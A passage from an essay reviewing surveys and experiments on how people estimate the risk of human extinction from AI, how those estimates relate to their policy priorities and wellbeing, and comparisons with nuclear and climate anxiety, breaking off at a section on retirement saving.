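Experiments can get closer to the cause, because researchers change one opinion and see whether the other changes too. Coleman and colleagues ran two. In the first, 1,000 Americans gave the probability of extinction at which preventing it should become the top priority. Half had first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The comparison made the scale of extinction more obvious, and this group's median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But when participants chose between reducing extinction risk and spending on five current issues, such as health care and education, the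 two groups gave nearly the same answers.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands. The training hardly changed their thresholds, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, which was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher scores mean giving extinction more priority over current issues, the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68.

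This is the closest these studies come to testing what happens when someone's estimate falls. The median estimate more than halved, but people's priorities didn't change. The training may have changed how people express a vague opinion as a number without changing the opinion. It also taught them that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority, which might have cancelled out the effect of the lower estimates, but then one would expect their thresholds to fall too. Neither experiment measured opinions on regulation or a pause, which could be more responsive.

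Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The untrained group in the second experiment leaned slightly towards current issues, while the comparison group in the first leaned slightly towards extinction, with an average of +0.54 on the same scale. That comparison group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone. Differences between the samples may have contributed, but a gap of more than a point suggests that what people read just before answering can affect their priorities.

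After the Harvard event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Higher estimates may have strengthened people's agreement, or the talk may have affected both directly. Nate Soares, the speaker, wrote the study with the event's moderator, and some people may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

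### Voters and experts

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. The experts had published at one of the three leading machine learning conferences. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, from loss of privacy to human extinction.

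Voters and experts both thought existential catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. Voters gave higher ratings overall for likelihood and impact, and thought existential catastrophes more likely than experts did. Voters were also more likely to want AI development to slow down, while experts were more likely to want it to keep its current pace or speed up. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage most of the risks.

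Voters may want a slower pace because they think catastrophe is more likely than experts do. But they also gave higher ratings to harms in general, so worry about jobs or privacy could explain the same preference. Experts differ from voters in other ways, since many of them earn a living from AI and presumably enjoy working on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. They emailed 8,000 experts and got 118 responses, so the people who replied may not be typical.

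A difference between two groups doesn't show that the same pattern holds among individuals within each group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

### Words and percentages

The same public can look alarmed or calm depending on the scale a survey uses. The median American in Coleman's studies put the chance of extinction from all causes at 5%, but two thirds of Americans said in a Politico poll that there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone might call even a 5% chance of extinction moderate.

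Ines, whose estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is 5%, could give very different answers to different pollsters without changing her mind.

| Statement (all polls from 2026) | Americans who agreed | What Ines might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% | probably yes |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% | no |
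| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore) | about 67% | depends on what she means by "moderate" |
| Almost certain that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore) | 17% | possibly yes |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% | yes |

Ines might agree with the fourth statement because it says only that AI could destroy humanity, not that it will. The 17% may therefore include people with a low p(doom), so it would be misleading to report it as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.

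"Concerned" is also ambiguous. One commenter on an earlier poll noted that "how concerned are you?" could ask how worried someone is after allowing for how unlikely the outcome is, or how much the outcome itself would trouble them. On the second reading, a person who is sure that AI will never kill everyone could answer "very concerned". In Britain on 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both reasonably call it realistic.

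Percentages avoid some of this ambiguity but have problems of their own. Many people find probabilities hard to work with, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Averages can also mislead, as they can in surveys of researchers. In Coleman's first study, Americans' median estimate was 5% and their mean estimate was 20%, so a headline could truthfully report either as the average. Coleman and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected humanity to last 100 years or less. That is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, since people who give an outcome a 5% chance don't expect it to happen.

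The answer format can also affect estimates. The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". People who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale, which may be one reason the median fell there. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was 0.01% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point, so a person who thought the risk was 0.1% had to choose either 0% or 1%.

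These scales are least precise at low probabilities, where precision would be most useful. On the assumptions used earlier, slowing AI development by a year breaks even at a risk between 0.5% and 4%. People with estimates below and above that range would have given the same answer in the Harvard survey, and both could have told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. A survey could test whether support changes at the levels of risk where cost-benefit arguments imply it should, but it would have to allow estimates below 1% and tell respondents what each policy would cost.

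## Why people with the same estimate want different things

Even if a survey measured everyone's estimate exactly, the estimates would leave much of their disagreement about policy unexplained. Suppose Ines and her brother both put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%. She campaigns for a pause, and he wouldn't sign a petition for one. He may believe that God decides when the world ends, or think that losing all of humanity is only slightly worse than losing most of it. Or he may agree with her about everything but hardly ever think about the risk.

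### Who causes the end and who could stop it

Psychologists who study belief in the end of the world have mostly asked whether people think it is near. Billet, White and colleagues expected other details of the belief to matter too in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). They developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis plan, they gave it to 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

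The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one type of global risk, which was economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. The three actions on offer were devoting 10% of US GDP to the risk, instituting martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order" (quoted in Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

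| Dimension of belief | What a high score means | How high scorers responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | the end will come soon | saw them as more severe, supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | people will bring it about | saw them as more severe, supported more extreme action |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | supported less extreme action |
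| Personal control | I can influence what happens | tolerated more risk, supported more extreme action |
| Emotional valence | the end will turn out to be good | tolerated more risk, supported more extreme action |

About 29% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that such people "care deeply" and want more done about current threats, which is some evidence against the idea that a very high p(doom) makes people give up. The evidence is indirect because "the end of the world" is a much looser phrase than "extinction". Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use it to mean the collapse of civilisation, or a transformation that leads to utopia.

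The two questions about cause help explain why people who are equally sure the world will end can disagree about trying to prevent it. Someone who expects humans to destroy it has a reason to restrain them, while someone who expects God to end it may think that trying to stop him is pointless or wrong.

The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, because people who welcome the end would seem to have less reason to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not account for the result. The choice of extreme actions may partly explain it, since someone who looks forward to the end of the present order might like the idea of overthrowing the government whatever the risk.

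These beliefs predicted people's responses only moderately well. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), they explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. A single measure with a correlation of 0.4 would explain about as much. StudyFinds contrasts these figures with the less than 6% of variation in end-of-world beliefs that political conservatism explained, but that figure doesn't show how well politics predicts people's responses to risk.

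Technology was one of the five types of risk for which beliefs about the end of the world predicted people's responses. Only about a fifth of the sample, or 280 people, would have answered questions about it, and the category included disinformation as well as AI, so the study couldn't distinguish participants alarmed by fake news from those alarmed by superintelligence. The study is therefore better evidence of how these beliefs relate to responses to global risks in general than to AI.

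The survey also can't show that the beliefs cause the responses. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reports that the wider evidence on end-time beliefs and attitudes to climate change is mixed, and describes young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse meant renewal more than destruction.

### How bad extinction would be

People who agree about the probability of extinction may disagree about how much would be lost. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and about 78% said it would. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

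The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. That ranking leaves open whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

If only deaths matter, the first step is four times as bad as the second, because it kills 80% of the population and the second kills the remaining 20%. But the second step also ends humanity's future. It is the worse step only if losing that future is worse than the deaths of another 60% of the population, or 4.8 billion people. The researchers say that someone who thinks the second step is worse finds extinction "uniquely bad".

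They tried several versions of the question on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The percentages below cover only participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile but live | 47% | 29% |
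| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore seem to focus on the victims, and they pay more attention to the lost future when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies. In the American sample, the difference between responses to sterility and death was small enough to be due to chance. A reminder a few sentences long doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people may not have a settled view about this, although some may just have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

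Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, mostly through a newsletter and social media groups. Of those who saw the plain version, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on the problem. Participants may also have come to it after taking up the cause, since Parfit's argument is well known in those circles.

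Religion may affect this judgement too. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reported that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. Extinction may seem a smaller loss to someone who believes that people survive death.

A cost-benefit calculation depends on the size of the loss as much as on its probability. The $10 trillion pause from the earlier examples, which halves the risk, breaks even at a p(doom) of 2% for someone who values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, and at 0.2% for someone who values it at ten times as much. If both put p(doom) at 1%, the first should oppose the pause and the second should support it.

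### Strong feelings and small chances

Two people may also react differently to the same probability because one of them is frightened. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that the size of a chance matters less to people when the outcome stirs strong feelings. They compared emotional outcomes with sums of money that people valued about equally. When the outcome was emotional, people reacted strongly to the difference between no chance and a small chance, but much less to the difference between a small chance and a large one. In another experiment, people asked for about the same amount of money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a 100% chance.

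*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) tested the idea on 40 students in Basel. Each student said how much she would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. A student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might then have to choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, so the second drug is better. If she ignored the probabilities, she would choose the first, because fever bothers her less. She would also have to choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

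Students chose the option with the better expected value 61% of the time when the losses were in money, but only 49% of the time when they were side effects. They reversed their choice in 46% of the pairs. Some of those reversals must be noise, since people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. But in a later experiment that tracked what participants looked at, they paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs. These results for side effects such as insomnia may not apply to human extinction, which might frighten people far more or might be too abstract to frighten them at all.

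Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) bases a theory of regulation on this insensitivity. He argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is, which puts governments under pressure to spend a great deal on tiny risks. He adds that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it didn't exist.

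Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% and values survival at $1 quadrillion may, if she is frightened, act as though the probability were 50% and support the $10 trillion pause, even though at 1% it is worth only $5 trillion to her. If she isn't frightened, she may treat 1% as zero and oppose $5 billion of testing that would be worth $100 billion. She could make both mistakes in the same year, depending on the news.

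In one of Coleman's experiments, training in expected value more than halved people's estimates of the probability of extinction but didn't change their priorities. Probability neglect might explain this, but that is speculative because the training wasn't meant to frighten anyone.

Sunstein accepts that people sometimes take probabilities into account. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would have to give them up so often. Pollsters who mention what people would lose from a pause may therefore get answers that depend more on p(doom). Sunstein also accepts that focusing on the worst case can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can for AI.

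### Many fears and few marchers

In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet in Jain's poll the following summer, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London with the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI described the march as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

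The march's turnout is a poor measure of the gap between fear and action, though SmarterArticles treats it as the most exact one. The march was in a different country from the polls and took place six months before Coxon resigned, and most people who support a cause never march for it. SmarterArticles also points out that AI is missing from Gallup's list of Americans' worries, but Gallup didn't offer AI as an option, so the list can't show where it would rank. Jain's poll is better evidence because the same people answered questions about extinction and about their priorities.

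One explanation is that the danger rarely comes to mind. Sunstein notes that more people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and fewer do as memories fade. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe the way they remember paying a medical bill. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study of more than 10,000 people who were more concerned about job losses, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity. This explanation fits Jain's finding that voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue hardly more often than others did.

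People may also doubt that anything they do will help. Most of Coleman's participants thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, so the doubt is more likely to be about their own influence. Someone who thinks a pause would halve the risk may still not march for one, because one more marcher will hardly affect whether it happens, and she will benefit from a pause whether or not she marches. Billet's results on personal control are consistent with this. But the same reasoning applies to every mass movement, including those with large protests, so it can't by itself explain why so few people protest about AI.

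Fear can also lead people to take private precautions, which a count of marchers would miss. Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues had looked at buying rural property. University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* describes an international survey in which 48% agreed that the world's future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

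Another possibility is that many of the fears are shallow. Someone who has never thought about extinction can quickly choose "somewhat likely" and then forget the question. The inconsistent answers in Coleman's first study suggest that this is common. The answers can't be meaningless, though, since Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support regulating it. A weakly held opinion may lead someone to tell a pollster that she favours a law without changing how she votes.

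Distrust of the people giving the warnings explains less. In September's Politico poll, only about half of Americans thought the AI leaders who warn of disaster believe what they say, and President Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax. But people who dismiss the warnings should be both less afraid and less active, so distrust wouldn't produce a gap between fear and action. People who suspect executives of exaggerating for commercial reasons also have a reason to want governments to supervise those executives.

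Low salience and doubt about one's own influence lead to different predictions. If the danger doesn't come to mind, a serious accident should quickly move AI up voters' priorities, as Jain expects. If people mainly think they can't change anything, an accident would frighten them without making many of them campaign. A close vote in Congress might move more of them to act, because a call to a senator would be more likely to affect the result.

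## What uncertainty about catastrophe does to wellbeing

A content writer who had always been prone to existential anxiety tried ChatGPT and began to worry about losing her job. She read up on AI, found an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and then a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and soon spent every free moment looking for other people's p(doom) estimates. In a forum post asking how others coped, she compared this to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. She didn't know how to live while unsure whether the danger was real, and she found it very hard to motivate herself to save money or look for a job she liked.

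Her distress might have come from believing that doom was likely, from not knowing what to believe, or from anxiety she already had. If high estimates cause distress, people who lower theirs should feel better. But if uncertainty causes it, someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% might feel worse than someone who puts it at 90%.

### Electric shocks and a 50% chance

Laboratory experiments suggest that uncertainty is stressful in itself. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 volunteers played a guessing game on a screen. On each of 320 trials, each volunteer saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, the volunteer got a painful electric shock. A correct guess earned five pence but didn't prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from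 10% to 90% and changed every 26 to 38 trials without warning, so the volunteers had to keep relearning the odds.

The volunteers rated their stress 65 times by moving a marker along a line. The researchers also tracked pupil size in 22 of them and sweating in 37, since both increase with arousal. Saliva samples from a smaller group confirmed that the shocks raised cortisol, a stress hormone. The researchers used each volunteer's guesses to work out how likely that person thought a shock was at any moment.

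Stress was highest when volunteers thought the chance was about 50%. It followed a standard measure of unpredictability, p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a shock. Pupil size and sweating followed it too. If distress about AI obeyed the same formula, it would vary with p(doom) like this:

| p(doom) | p × (1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 19% |
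| 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

The experiment shows that a given amount of danger is more stressful when people can't predict it. Whenever one rock had a 90% chance of hiding a snake, the other had a 10% chance. If the two rocks came up about equally often, volunteers got shocks on roughly half the trials throughout, and only their ability to predict the shocks changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the danger itself grows, as it does when p(doom) rises from 10% to 50%. It doesn't imply that someone at 90% would be no more distressed than someone at 10%, or that someone at 90% would feel much worse if good news brought her down to 50%, both of which are hard to believe.

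Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, used one cue that always preceded a shock to the hand, one that did so half the time, and one that never did. The uncertain cue evoked high anxiety, consistent with their view that people find uncertain situations more stressful than certain ones. But certain extinction would end everything a person cares about, unlike a certain shock, which is over in a moment.

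The volunteers' uncertainty also differed from most people's uncertainty about AI. de Berker and colleagues separated unpredictability when the odds are known, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty about what the odds are and how fast they are changing. Unpredictability at known odds was the best predictor of stress overall, although it was the best predictor for only an estimated 41% of people. With AI, the main problem is that nobody knows the odds, and that kind of uncertainty predicted stress less well.

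The time scales are also very different. Each trial ended within seconds, and all of them together took about half an hour, not counting breaks and stress ratings. A person who worries about extinction may wait decades without finding out whether she was right. She might get used to the thought, or it might wear her down. De Berker and colleagues say that long-term stress may not behave like the short-term stress they measured.

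Stress may have been useful in the experiment, because the volunteers whose stress most closely tracked the unpredictability also made the best guesses. That fits Kurth's account of anxiety as a prompt to look for information. But the volunteers found out after every guess whether they were right, whereas the content writer could read p(doom) estimates for months without learning which to trust.

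People also differ in their intolerance of uncertainty, the tendency to find uncertainty itself threatening even when a bad outcome is unlikely. Someone highly intolerant of uncertainty might get little relief from lowering her p(doom) from 10% to 1%, because neither figure rules doom out. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review (Jo, 2026), describes intolerance of uncertainty and a reduced sense of control as key mechanisms of anxiety, and suggests that a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce catastrophic fears about AI.

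Intolerance of uncertainty doesn't seem to affect wellbeing simply by strengthening the body's stress response. De Berker and colleagues gave 43 of their volunteers a questionnaire on it and found that scores were negatively related to pupil size. Nobody seems to have tested whether intolerance of uncertainty predicts distress among people who give the same p(doom).

### Four decades of nuclear weapons

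People have lived with the possibility of nuclear war for much longer than any experiment could last. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one third, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, which is higher than Hinton's estimate for AI.

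Yet the typical adult seldom thought or worried about nuclear war. Fiske pointed out that most people would be very upset if a doctor gave them the same odds of dying from cancer. When interviewers asked, people did say that nuclear war frightened them, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

Some early research described by Fiske suggests that people's distress about nuclear war depended on what they thought anyone could do about it. One group thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and reported little anxiety. Another group thought war was highly probable, took that as a reason to enjoy life now, and worried only moderately. Supporters of disarmament worried most. So people who thought war was likely weren't reliably distressed, and those who believed it was avoidable may have found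 it harder to put out of their minds.

Average distress can be low even when a minority suffer a good deal. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä et al., 2004) followed Finnish students from ten high schools. In the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, the students reported how often they had feared nuclear war over the past month. About 27% of the girls and 14% of the boys had feared it at least once a week. Five years later, 626 of the students completed a questionnaire on symptoms such as strain, depression and sleeplessness, and the researchers treated a score of five or more as a sign of a common mental disorder.

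| Group at the start | Students | Share with a high score five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Never feared nuclear war | 262 | 24% |
| Feared it less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Feared it once a week or more | 141 | 42% |
| Low general anxiety | 193 | 13% |
| Medium general anxiety | 290 | 33% |
| High general anxiety | 143 | 51% |

Students who feared nuclear war weekly still had about twice the odds of a high score after the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and for immature ways of coping with conflict, such as denial. The researchers describe this as double the risk, but odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when an outcome is common. Before any adjustment, the share with a high score was about 1.7 times as large among these students as among those who never feared nuclear war.

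According to the paper's title, fear increases the risk, but Poikolainen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that fear may only be a sign of an existing vulnerability. They excluded 23 students who had already used mental health services, but students with untreated problems would have stayed in the study, and nobody completed the symptom questionnaire at the start. Adjusting for the other factors lowered the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01. They take this as evidence that no important factor was missing, but it is weak evidence because they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

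The study also didn't ask how likely the students thought nuclear war was. It would count a student who had nightmares about it every week as fearful even if he thought it almost impossible, but not one who calmly put the chance at 50%.

*Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) followed young Germans for 21 years from 1985, when their average age was 14. Those who had thought the threat of nuclear war was high but had not joined the peace movement later reported worse mental health than activists of the same age. Boehnke and Wong conclude that failing to act against a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. But the activists had fewer worries about their own lives from the beginning, so they may have been better off for other reasons. To find out whether perceiving a high threat did any harm, one would also have to compare non-activists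 who saw a high threat with non-activists who saw little.

More recent studies survey people at only one point in time. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have symptoms of depression (odds ratio 1.22), as were people who were more afraid of conventional war (odds ratio 1.25). If the thought of annihilation were especially harmful, one would expect a stronger association for nuclear war.

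Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 suitable studies published since the end of the Cold War. They left out research on clinical mental health, which they think needs its own review.

### Climate anxiety

Researchers have studied climate change much more, and their results fairly consistently link anxiety about it to lower wellbeing. Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, reports on a meta-analysis by the psychologist Clara Kühner and colleagues of 94 studies, covering 170,000 people in 27 countries. Kühner calls climate anxiety a "double-edged sword". People with more of it had lower wellbeing, but they were also more likely to save energy, join community campaigns and support climate policies.

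Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, in *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing*, combined 25 studies and found that the two correlate at about −0.3. A correlation of that size means that differences in climate anxiety account for about 9% of the variation in wellbeing. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* found that young adults' anxiety about the environment correlated at 0.29 with depression and 0.34 with general anxiety.

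Part of the correlation arises because the questions themselves measure wellbeing. All the studies that Gago and colleagues combined used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which includes questions about having nightmares about climate change, crying because of it, and finding it hard to sleep or work. Anyone who reports most of these already has low wellbeing. A person who thinks a climate disaster is very likely but has none of these symptoms would get a low score. The scale therefore measures the harm that worry is doing, and its scores are little evidence of how a higher credence affects wellbeing.

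Kühner's team found that the links with wellbeing and action remained after they controlled for general anxiety, so climate anxiety is probably not just general anxiety. But all 94 studies were correlational. The size of such effects also varies widely from place to place. Leiva-Bianchi, Ahumada-Méndez and colleagues (2026), in *The psychosocial impact of climate change*, ran eight meta-analyses of climate-related experiences and worries, and in several of them the range of results expected from a new study included no effect.

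What people worry about may affect their wellbeing as much as how worried they are. Gago and colleagues describe earlier research in which people could worry mainly about nature, distant strangers or the future of the world without the mental health problems that sometimes come with worry about oneself and one's family. Human extinction caused by AI could prompt both kinds of worry. Ines and her brother might each put the chance of it at 5%, but she might suffer more because she pictures her own children dying while he thinks about humanity's lost future.

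Experiments give little support for the idea that frightening people is worth some distress, despite the link between anxiety and action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, but none of the 11 interventions increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and about half reduced it. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* also found that gloomy arguments did not get more people to do an effortful task for the environment, and in the pooled data slightly fewer did it.

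Gloomy messages can affect political groups differently. In an analysis covering 60 countries, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* found that a message designed to provoke negative emotions lowered support for climate policies more among conservatives than among liberals.

Different unpleasant emotions may have different effects. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* found that people in Britain who were feeling fear were more supportive of climate policy, while those feeling dread were not. Neither emotion predicted whether they took action. The study couldn't show that fear caused the support, and the emotions it measured didn't have to be about the climate.

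### What studies of AI anxiety measure

Research on AI anxiety is growing quickly, but most of it isn't about extinction. The usual questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has 21 items. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, which used it with music students, eight are about learning to use AI, six about losing one's job, four about the risks of AI in society, and three about human-like machines. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 meta-analysis, included only studies that used the same scale. A nurse who expects AI to kill everyone could still score quite low if she enjoys using it at work and isn't afraid for her job.

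Jo separates fear of catastrophe from four other kinds of AI anxiety: worries about keeping up, losing one's role at work, being unable to control or trust AI systems, and the blurring line between people and machines. One kind can lead to another, as when the content writer's fear for her job led her to read about extinction.

Jo emphasizes that AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis and that there is limited evidence that it causes mental illness. In one study Jo cites, stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety among 217 Romanian adults. But the researchers surveyed participants only once and used a general measure of stress from technology, so the result provides almost no evidence about fear of extinction.

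Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is realistic or out of proportion to the threat. For most fears they can consult an expert, but experts disagree widely about p(doom). A clinician can still tell whether a patient has stopped sleeping, working or seeing friends.

There seems to be no published study that measures both people's numerical p(doom) and their wellbeing. There also seems to be no good survey of wellbeing among people who work on AI safety, who think about the danger every day and often give high estimates. Even if a survey showed that they were happy, it could understate the distress the work causes, because people who couldn't bear it may have left.

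### Which causes which

If such a study found that people with higher estimates were more distressed, the simplest explanation would be that it is upsetting to think a catastrophe is likely. The content writer's experience gives this some support, since she found it reassuring that the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers was around 5%, far below the figures she had been hearing.

Anxious people may also give higher estimates. Dolan (2021), in *Anxiety disorder symptoms are more common among those with left-wing political views*, reports a British study in which people with symptoms of anxiety disorders tended to be more concerned about the environment and economic inequality. This seems to reflect a general tendency to worry, though concern about the world could be making some of them anxious.

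General anxiety alone could produce a correlation between p(doom) and distress about AI. Suppose it correlates at 0.6 with distress and 0.3 with p(doom). Then p(doom) and distress would correlate at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, even if neither affected the other.

Alarming material could make people both think doom more likely and worry about it more, by giving them reasons to expect it and vivid scenes to imagine. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found only a weak correlation among Czech students in 2022 between fear of nuclear war and how often they followed news of the fighting. Fear may also affect how much people read, leading some to read more and others to stop.

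Distress may even lower people's estimates of the risk. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that young Americans tended to decide that nuclear war was not an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic about it. If people who can't bear a high p(doom) talk themselves out of it, the people who still have one will be those who can live with it. A survey could then find no correlation between p(doom) and distress, even though high estimates had made many people miserable.

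Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every month for their p(doom), with the event and period specified, and measuring their distress about AI, their general anxiety and how much they read about the subject. A panel started before September 2026 could have shown whether people's estimates rose before their distress did when Coxon resigned. But the order wouldn't prove causation, since his posts could have raised distress immediately and estimates a week later without one causing the other.

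Experiments could separate the explanations better, because each predicts a different result when researchers change one thing at random.

| What researchers change | If high estimates cause distress | If anxiety raises estimates | If alarming material raises both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show people a higher or lower forecast, as a plain number | distress follows p(doom) | distress stays the same | distress stays the same |
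| Treat general anxiety | p(doom) stays the same | p(doom) falls | p(doom) stays the same |
| Ask people to avoid AI news for a month | distress falls only if p(doom) does | little change in either | both fall |

More than one of the explanations could be true. The experiment with forecasts would be cheap and could use real ones, such as the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI researchers' median of 5%. Coleman and colleagues did something similar with their training in expected value, but they studied people's priorities, not their wellbeing.

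To find out whether uncertainty itself harms wellbeing, researchers would need to ask people for a range as well as a single estimate of the risk. Someone who is confident that the risk is close to 5% and someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% might both answer "5%". If not knowing the odds distresses people, the person with the wider range should be worse off, and evidence that the risk is about 5% should make her feel better even though her p(doom) stays the same.

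## How to live and plan with a belief in possible catastrophe

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. People with lower estimates have also wondered about their savings. After Coxon resigned, a column in The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), asked whether it still made sense to invest in a pension. In a simple model of saving, a 10% risk makes very little difference.

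### How much to save

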